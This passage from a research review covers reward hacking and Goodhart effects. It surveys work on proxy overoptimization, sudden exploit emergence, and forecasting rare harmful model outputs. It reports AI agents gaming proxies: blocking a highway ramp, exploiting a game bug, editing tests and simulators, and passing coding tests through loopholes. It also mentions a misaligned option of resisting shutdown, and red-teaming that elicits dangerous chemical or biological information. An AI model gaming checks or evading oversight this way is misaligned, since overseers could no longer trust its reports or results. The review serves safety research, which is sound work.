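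The theorem proves that the bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training under a fixed penalty is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence. They are more worried about training that adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence near a target, because the easiest way to gain more reward may then be to make the hacked answers more extreme. In earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, and acted much like stopping early.

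#### Tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models that had performed reasonably well on a standard benchmark, one built on Pythia (1.4 billion parameters) and one called Starling (7 billion). Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts roughly followed bell curves. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because an outlier could indicate a heavy tail but another statistical test was consistent with a light one.

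Random samples reveal little about the far tail. In the one-in-a-million example, a sample of 16,000 answers would have only a 1.6 percent chance of containing the exploit. Because of this limit, Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token strings that Starling scores highly. The best string scored only a couple of points above a typical answer, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. This is better evidence than sampling alone, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out that a stronger search would find a heavy tail.

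They also measured the tail of the reward, whereas the theory concerns the tail of the error. A light-tailed reward implies a light-tailed error unless extreme errors and extreme goal values cancel out, which they consider unlikely. Future rewards may be heavy-tailed, as quantities such as financial returns are. A developer can make any reward light-tailed by capping it, but a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit losses beyond the cap. A cap also doesn't prevent the exploit in the one-in-a-million example, which only has to score higher than the ordinary answers.

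### When the error depends on the goal

If these reward models have light tails, independence would guarantee that the goal rises, yet the gold score fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because errors and goal values aren't independent. Optimizing for answers with large errors may also select for features that people dislike. They mention two other possible explanations, that OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails or that better searches would find heavy tails in open models too.

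Dependence can do damage that simple checks would miss. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal follows a standard bell curve, and the error is zero unless the goal value lies between −1 and 1. For those middling answers the error follows a bell curve with variance 4. The proxy is unbiased at every goal value. But very high proxy scores come almost entirely from middling answers with lucky errors, so the goal stops improving. (They give its limit as 0. It should be 1, because the errors still favor the upper end of the middling range, but the goal is stuck in either case.)

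El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every goal value, but its tail gets thicker as the goal value gets lower. The average goal value then falls to minus infinity as the proxy rises. Checking the error's average and variance at every goal value would not reveal the problem. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which large errors tend to accompany low goal values, and a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. Heavier tails are more dangerous when the error is independent of the goal, so the direction of the tail's effect depends on how the error and the goal are linked.

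These examples make some people doubt that the theory can predict anything. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post version of the main theorem, one participant argued that developers shouldn't train AI systems to maximize a fixed heavy-tailed reward, since the result depends mostly on how good the outcomes with extreme errors are. Another concluded that "we can predict effectively nothing without independence". That is too strong, since the theorem about the KL penalty doesn't need independence, and researchers can measure how good high-error answers are wherever their optimizer produces some. But the reassuring half of the theory does need independence, so the objection is fair when that half is applied to optimizers that reach new kinds of answers.

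### Why the goal turns down at a particular point

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn geometrically. They consider an agent with finitely many situations and finitely many actions in each. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counted less. Using these frequencies as coordinates makes every policy a point in a space with many dimensions. The possible points form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The solid has this shape because frequencies can't be negative and because what the agent does now limits where it can be later.

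A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises the goal at a constant rate until the point hits a face. The point then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy most. The path usually meets several faces before it reaches the highest proxy score, and the goal may start to fall at any of them.

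In a two-dimensional example, suppose the proxy and the goal point in directions 60 degrees apart. In open space, each unit of movement raises the proxy by 1 and the goal by 0.5. The path then hits a wall that turns it 60 degrees further away from the goal. Each unit along the wall raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the goal by 0.5. A researcher who measured the goal only before the wall would see it rise in a straight line.

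But the proxy now rises half as fast, and Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown in a stopping rule. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most $\theta$. If the path makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy, the proxy rises at a rate proportional to $\cos\varphi$. The goal could be falling only if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. So the developer should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its gain in open space. In the example, $\sin 60° = 0.87$ and the rate after the wall is 0.5, so the rule stops the path at the wall.

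The experiments used randomly generated problems, including small grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 situations, and pairs of reward functions at various angles. The goal rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, a figure that applies to this mix of random problems and not to real systems. When given the right angle, the stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses reward because it has to stop as soon as any goal within the angle could be falling, even though most such goals would still be rising.

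If the developer sets the angle $\theta$ too low, the rule may allow as much damage as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive judgments of the true reward, which is feasible for ordinary errors but much less reliable for rare exploits. Suppose a question has a million equally likely answers, and the proxy and goal agree on all of them except one exploit, which has a proxy score of 10 and a goal value of 0. If the other values come from a standard normal distribution, the angle between the two rewards is only about 0.6 degrees. A researcher who judged 10,000 random answers would have a 99 percent chance of missing the exploit and therefore estimating the angle as zero. With $\theta = 0$, the rule would not stop the optimizer before it reached the exploit.

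### How much would a designer have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) examines how much a designer would have to communicate about human preferences to make a proxy safe for an extremely capable agent. It considers "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. In its example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and edits the simulator to keep passing. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

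In Marklund and colleagues' formal model, the agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer's true reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1. The first of two baselines is the best average result from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes, which roughly corresponds to the agent doing nothing useful. The second, $\overline{V}$, is the best average result when a capable agent pursues a reward function unrelated to human preferences. They assume the second is near zero and far below the first, because most outcomes a powerful agent could create would be bad for people. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

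If the agent is to stay above that threshold, the proxy $\hat{r}$ must contain at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{p}\; D_{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2)\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, and $\overline{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the second baseline's results. The divergence measures roughly how much information it takes to pick out one safe outcome. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p$ is the highest of these averages.

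The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If all outcomes are sorted at random into $1/p$ boxes and only one box turns out to be available, the agent will take the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that box. The proxy must therefore rank a safe outcome highest in most of the boxes, and if rewards are independent, what the designer communicates about one box doesn't help with the others.

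Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and $\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2$ is 0.001. The divergence is then about 4 bits, and if $p$ is one in a billion, the requirement is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers carries at most 100,000 bits. Making $p$ ten times smaller makes the requirement ten times larger, whereas replacing 0.001 with one in a million only raises the divergence from about 4 bits to 9. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger, with perhaps terabytes needed to describe one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes needed for a full contingency plan.

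The result depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, but real preferences have patterns. Someone who dislikes blackouts in one city will dislike them in another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward within each group and independent rewards between groups. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same environments, so a whole group is no easier to reach than one of its members. But if the groups are broad enough that a capable agent could almost always reach some member of a given group, $p$ is close to 1 and the requirement shrinks to a few bits. "The grid keeps running safely" might be such a group. A defender of the theorem would reply that many ways of keeping the grid running are terrible for other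 reasons, so the group doesn't have a single reward. The disagreement is about how far human preferences can be compressed. Experiments can partly address it by testing whether reward models correctly judge outcomes unlike their training examples. Information from any source counts toward the requirement, including whatever a reward model learned about people from ordinary text before it was trained on human comparisons of answers.

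Their result for agents of limited capability, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. The agent now starts from the best uninformed policies and trades proxy reward against KL divergence from them, with a parameter $\lambda$ setting the strength of optimization. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy that fits within that limit beats the uninformed baseline at some $\lambda$ above zero, as long as some of the starting policies are sometimes truly better than others. This holds because, for small $\lambda$, performance on the goal changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and goal among the starting policies, so any proxy with positive covariance helps at first.

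An early improvement in the goal therefore can't disprove the catastrophe theorem, because both results can hold for the same proxy. The second theorem also proves only that a helpful $\lambda$ exists, without estimating how large $\lambda$ can be before the goal starts to get worse. A developer would need that estimate to limit optimization as a safeguard.

Marklund and colleagues derive these results for an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. They expect that correcting the objective as the agent acts could work better, but they have no theorem about how much better. They also note that companies usually deploy a model with its parameters frozen after training, and that such a model does not explicitly maximize anything while people are using it. They leave open whether it behaves as if it did.

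## Do exploits appear gradually or suddenly as agents become more capable?

In theory, an exploit can appear with no warning in the average goal value, but how often real exploits do so has to be measured. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) investigated this by training agents of different strengths on the same flawed proxies in four simulators. In one, the agent drives some of the cars on a highway while a standard model of human driving controls the others. In another, the agent sets the severity of social distancing rules during a COVID epidemic in a population based on Austin, Texas. In the other two, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes or flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

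They wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks. Four include the right considerations but weight them wrongly, four measure something other than the goal, and one covers only part of the road. For each proxy, they trained networks of many sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and measured how well each network achieved the goal.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Goal fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
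|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for lane changes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed replaces commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed counts only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID | too little weight on health | no | no |
| COVID | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth flying | no | no |
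| Riverraid | added penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk replaces cost of treatment | yes | no |

In five cases, performance on the goal fell as the proxy score rose. In four of these, Pan and colleagues found a phase transition, a size at which performance on the goal dropped sharply. The agents' behavior typically changed qualitatively at the same point.

### Blocking the ramp

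The clearest case is the highway proxy that replaces commute time with average speed. The agent controls cars entering from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slows the traffic already on the highway. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. The highway cars, which are far more numerous, then never had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average commute got much longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

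A made-up example shows why the proxy, average speed, can reward a car for stopping instead of merging. Suppose 20 cars could all travel at 30 meters per second, but one of them has to merge, which slows everyone to 28. If that car stops instead, the other 19 travel at 30 and the average is 28.5. Stopping gives a higher average whenever merging would slow the average car by more than a twentieth. Because stopping and merging are very different behaviors, an agent that switches from one to the other abruptly changes how well the goal is met.

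Stopping a car is easy, though. A network of any size can output "brake" at every moment, and the policy that Pan and colleagues chose as a trustworthy reference for this task had one hidden layer of four units. Network size therefore probably affected whether training found the exploit, not whether the network could carry it out, and what training finds can depend on luck.

In the COVID case, the agent sees test results each day and can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, on a five-stage scale. The proxy counts health and economic costs but omits political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules are unpopular when hospitals look quiet. Someone who cared less about popularity might prefer the larger networks' policy, so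 whether it is an exploit depends on how much weight the goal gives to political cost.

### The proxies that looked harmless

The trend across network sizes can hide an exploit that only some agents find, so a "no" in the table does not always mean that nothing went wrong. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the goal was the game's score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so proxy and goal rose together. But some agents found a bug that keeps the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running. These agents got a high proxy score because the plane survived without needing to shoot.

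The other Riverraid proxy put too little weight on smooth flying. With longer training, the proxy and the goal improved together at first, but then performance on the goal got worse. Larger networks did not make it worse. A proxy may therefore be safe as agents get stronger in one way but unsafe as they get stronger in another.

Pan and colleagues also varied two other dimensions of capability. In the traffic simulator, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps lowered the goal score while the proxy score stayed roughly constant. In the COVID simulator, they gave the agent better information by increasing the rate of random testing. The goal score fell slightly, and the proxy score again stayed about the same. Monitoring only the proxy score would not have revealed the decline in either case.

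In the insulin case, performance on the goal fell gradually, without a phase transition. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the goal was low treatment cost for a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. A gradual decline makes sense because an agent can increase insulin in small amounts, unlike the all-or-nothing choice of whether a car merges.

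### How far the evidence goes

Pan and colleagues conclude that "trend extrapolation alone is not enough to ensure the safety of ML systems". One convincing example, such as the highway case, is enough to support that claim. Showing that sudden failures are typical would take more evidence, since three of the four phase transitions come from the traffic simulator and the researchers designed every proxy to be flawed.

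The networks were also small and the tasks narrow, so the agents could not reason about how their score was computed. Larger language models might discover exploits earlier because they already know many tricks, or over a wider range of sizes because there are many exploits for them to find.

The number of networks tested limits how precisely anyone can locate a transition. Pan and colleagues also assembled a benchmark from networks of varying size, which has 13 clearly labeled policies for the COVID proxy that omits political cost. If 13 networks cover a thousandfold range of sizes, evenly spaced on a log scale, each is about 1.8 times as large as the one before. A drop that looks instant could therefore be a steady decline over nearly a doubling in size. That decline may still seem sudden to a developer, because successive models can differ in size by much more than that. The GPT-3 models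 available to outside researchers in early 2023 had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

Differences between training runs are a more serious problem. Pan and colleagues averaged each policy's results in the benchmark over 5 or 32 simulated episodes, which shows how that policy behaves but not whether a second training run at the same size would have found the same policy. They report no repeated training runs. Suppose that each run either discovers the exploit or doesn't, and that the chance of discovery at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. The chance rises steadily, but with one run at each size, there is a 57 percent chance of seeing a single jump, where no run below some size discovers the exploit and every run from that size up does, and the size at which the jump appears would be mostly luck.

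### Are sudden abilities real?

Researchers have argued about whether language models gain abilities gradually or suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Wei and colleagues warn that risks, such as inadvertent deception, could emerge in the same way.

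In one of their examples, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers who built it suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the major changes they had proposed. A developer could similarly misjudge why a current model never uses some exploit.

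The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data may be part of the reason. If exploits behave similarly, a size found to be safe in one model family may not be safe in another.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability $p$, and $p$ rises smoothly with model size. If the test gives credit only when all $L$ digits are right, and errors are independent, the score is $p^L$, which stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei listed on a large benchmark appeared under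 one of two all-or-nothing scores.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses GPT-3 models doing arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability can come from the choice of score. When the score counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When the score stayed all-or-nothing but the test had more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The paper also produces artificial "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough score. It doesn't claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

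The same arithmetic is less reassuring for exploits. Suppose an exploit takes several steps, the agent completes each with probability $p$, and the agent earns nothing unless all of them succeed.

| Success per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

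An agent whose success rate per step rises from 80 to 95 percent becomes about 30 times as likely to complete a 20-step exploit. An all-or-nothing score is appropriate here because an agent that fails halfway through tampering with a test gains nothing. The jump in successful exploits is therefore real, even though the underlying skill improves smoothly.

The mirage argument is useful because it implies that a developer who knew the steps of an exploit could measure the success rate of each one and forecast the jump. But the developer would have to know the exploit in advance, just as researchers need to know the right answer to give partial credit for addition.

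The mirage objection applies less to Pan and colleagues' results, because commute times and health costs are graded measures, not pass-or-fail scores. But the results come from few runs and a narrow range of tasks.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replies directly to Schaeffer and colleagues. It compares three scores on multiple-choice exams, two of which are continuous. All three improved abruptly once the model's loss (its average error in predicting ordinary text) fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. The remaining jumps include cases where training runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two separate groups, which would make a single run per model size misleading.

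*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up when the score, test subset or prompt changes, and if someone can identify the mechanism. The mechanism in the highway result is easy to identify, since anyone who watches the simulation can see the cars stop. Hidden mechanisms may also give early warning of a sudden change. In the small networks of *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), useful internal features build up gradually before the network suddenly masters the whole task.

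### Smooth averages of separate jumps

Even when individual changes are abrupt, an average over many of them can be smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use this to explain why a language model's loss falls so predictably with size while particular abilities seem to appear from nowhere. They suppose that a network learns separate skills, each either learned or not, in order of how often the training data call for them. If the $k$-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then after the network has learned $n$ skills, the loss that remains to be removed is proportional to

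$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

This is a smooth curve, although every step along it is a jump.

The paper illustrates this with a toy problem made of 500 subtasks, each asking whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the most common subtask makes up about 35 percent of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. On each subtask the network makes no progress for a while and then improves quickly. The average loss still falls smoothly because the subtasks improve at different times. If the rarest subtask were an exploit, learning it would lower the average loss by only about one part in 17,000 of the total possible improvement, too little to notice.

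Real language models fit this picture less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They say that the sharp drops could be noise, since they didn't repeat runs with different seeds, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a different model of the order in which skills arrive and argues that it fits published measurements better. Both models assume that skills are discrete, so a better fit doesn't test that assumption. Kangaslahti and colleagues provide more direct evidence. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), they split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average conceals.

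The smooth overoptimization curves are averages too. Gao and colleagues show an individual case behind one curve by printing the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as the number of samples grows.

| Samples (n) | Winning answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | a pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
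| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something used for stirring | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is selected at n = 10, but a worse one replaces it by n = 30. The gold score then drops further, recovers, and ends at its highest value when the answer is a pothole, which shows that the gold model is also flawed. The average curve, by contrast, rises and falls steadily.

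For any one question, the gold score must move in jumps, because it can change only when a new draw beats all the earlier ones. The second draw does so half the time, the third a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of winners in 30,000 draws is therefore $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{30{,}000}$, or about 11. Each new winner can move the gold score up or down. These changes come at different points for different questions, so averaging over many questions hides them.

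Averaging over questions hides sudden drops only if the bad answers appear at different points. An exploit that works on every question would affect all of them at about the same point, and the average would fall sharply. Reward models that slightly misjudge tornadoes on one question and length on another are likely to produce smooth curves. An exploit in an automated test is more likely to work on every question.

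Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on a test program with loopholes. One loophole lets a model pass without solving the problem by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The average pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 of training and then fell to 12 percent, while the hack rate rose over the final sixty steps to about 65 percent. An average over many problems can therefore fall sharply when the same few loopholes are available on all of them. But the drop came with longer training, so it doesn't show whether hacking would also appear suddenly as models get larger. The definition of a hack also adds a threshold, because it requires a high score on the flawed tests and a very low one on the full tests. Programs that pass some of the full tests fall into a separate category.

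### What exactly is sudden

An exploit's expected damage per task is the product of the chance $q$ that the agent has found the exploit and can carry it out, the share $u$ of tasks on which the agent then uses it, and the harm $h$ from each use. Each factor can jump without the others, and moderate increases in several factors can multiply into a large one. If $q$ rises from 1 to 50 percent and $u$ from 5 to 95 percent, the damage rises 950-fold even if $h$ stays the same.

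The chance of having the exploit can rise gradually even in cases that look abrupt, as in the one-in-a-million example. Models may also attempt an exploit before they can carry it out. In the coding experiments of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models allowed to edit their own tests tried to do so from the start, but mostly failed because they wrote tests that their own programs couldn't pass. They stopped trying for a while, then returned to rewriting tests and succeeded. This pattern held across five random seeds for both models. If only successful exploits were counted, the behavior would have seemed to appear suddenly. Counting attempts would have revealed the tendency early, although the temporary drop in attempts would have looked reassuring.

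An agent's use of an exploit can rise abruptly once the agent has discovered it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested AI models on text games over long sessions in which they kept a memory of earlier games. Models often needed several games to discover a planted exploit, perhaps by chance, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Use can also jump when the task changes and the model stays the same. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates rise sharply once a task involves a chain of five steps.

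Harm, which the goal measures, can behave differently from the other two quantities. An agent that gives slightly more insulin than necessary does slightly more harm, so a developer has time to notice, but a car that blocks a ramp does its full harm the first time.

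## Can failures too rare to see in a small test be forecast?

A company may test a model on a thousand requests and then let it answer a billion. If the model gives a harmful answer to one request in 100,000, the test has a 99 percent chance of finding no harmful answers, while the billion requests will produce about 10,000. When the first failure does all its harm immediately, a developer can't wait to count failures and needs a measurement that changes before any occur.

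Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to forecast such failures. A test normally records only whether each answer was bad. But a language model picks its answers partly at random, so every query has some probability of producing a bad answer, even if the answer in the test was fine. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability. It is much higher for some queries than for others, and the highest value in a set tends to grow as the set gets larger. Looking for the worst of n queries is a kind of best-of-n search, and Jones and colleagues compare adding queries to adding steps of optimization. Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries from a test of 1,000 is therefore an extrapolation to a larger search.

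### Extending a line through the ten worst queries

The method starts by estimating the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query and converting it into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

The score is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1 percent, 0.4 for 50 percent and 2.3 for 90 percent. Next, the method ranks the scores and keeps the ten highest. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks the level that about one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest marks the level that about one in 100 reaches. If $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of queries scoring above $\psi$, the method fits a straight line through the ten points and solves it for the score that one query in $n$ should exceed:

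$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad \psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

(The paper prints the second formula with the wrong sign before $b$.) The slope $a$ is negative, so $\psi_n$ rises with $n$. Converting back from scores to probabilities gives a power law, in which each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives a probability of one in a million at one query in 100, and one in 10,000 at one query in 1,000. The factor is then two thirds, and the forecasts are:

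| Number of queries (n) | $-\log p$ | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 1.8 | 16% |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest draw follows one of three families of distributions after rescaling. In the Gumbel family, $\log S$ becomes a straight line far enough out. The theory doesn't determine which family applies to a given model and set of queries. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family by analogy with the power laws that describe a language model's loss during training, then tested whether it worked.

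### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They measured how likely four Claude models were to answer each query with one particular sentence containing the information. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get that answer.

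The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average size of the error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
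|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer overall | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline's poor results are a reason to be cautious about any method that infers extremes from typical cases, including the early-stopping rule of Yano and colleagues. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the line's average error for the worst query from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, but the bell curve's only from 2.4 to 2.3.

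But if 72 percent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7 orders, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. A developer who wants to know whether a failure will happen at all may not care whether its probability is one in a billion or one in a trillion.

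The method did better in a more realistic test, where Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the information. Its forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be as bad as the worst in the test. When the worst query's probability was below 50 percent in the test and above it in deployment, the forecast correctly exceeded 50 percent three times out of four.

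They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown, and varied the instructions that described the model's job. When no instructions in the test made the misaligned option the more likely choice, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The advantage is small, and answers to short synthetic questions may not reflect how a model acts.

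The longest forecasts covered 900 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, since that extends the line only a little further on a logarithmic scale. But the line is fitted to the ten highest scores, which span a factor of ten in rarity whatever the size of the test. From a test of 1,000 queries, a forecast for 90,000 extends the line beyond the data by about twice its fitted length, and a forecast for a billion extends it by six times its fitted length. Nobody has checked the line that far out, because doing so would take about a billion queries.

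### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

The other common way to search is to try the same task many times. Experiments on mathematics problems and on getting past a model's refusals found that the average failure rate over a set of tasks falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts $k$. (Strictly, the power law describes the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate once most tasks have succeeded.) This was odd, because a task with success probability $p$ on each attempt fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$.

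Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the discrepancy by the spread of difficulty. The easy tasks succeed early and drop out of the average, so the remaining failures come from harder and harder tasks. If the density of tasks with success probability $p$ behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$ near zero, the average failure rate for large $k$ is

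$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $f$ is the density and $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends on $b$. For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $b = 1$ and the average failure rate is exactly $1/(k+1)$. After 100 attempts, about 1 percent of tasks remain unsolved. A single task with a 50 percent success rate would have a chance of less than one in $10^{30}$ of remaining unsolved.

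Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions an average power law implies this distribution of difficulty. In data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, they find that individual tasks followed exponentials, as the explanation requires.

The power law fails when the set contains no sufficiently hard tasks. Every harmful prompt succeeded against Llama 3 8B, a small open model, within the allowed number of attempts, and the average success rate rose faster than any power law. Any finite set of tasks must eventually behave this way, because after enough attempts the hardest task accounts for nearly all the remaining failures. If some tasks are impossible for the model, the average failure rate instead levels off at their share of the set.

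A finite test can't distinguish a very hard task from an impossible one. If a model fails a task 10,000 times, its success probability could be one in a million or zero. To forecast the power law, Schaeffer and colleagues count the tasks with no successes and assume that task difficulty follows a smooth distribution. On simulated data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line directly to the success rates. However, if an exploit works only when an agent knows how its scoring program is written, the success probability may be zero for one model but not for its successor.

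### Queries of a kind the test never contained

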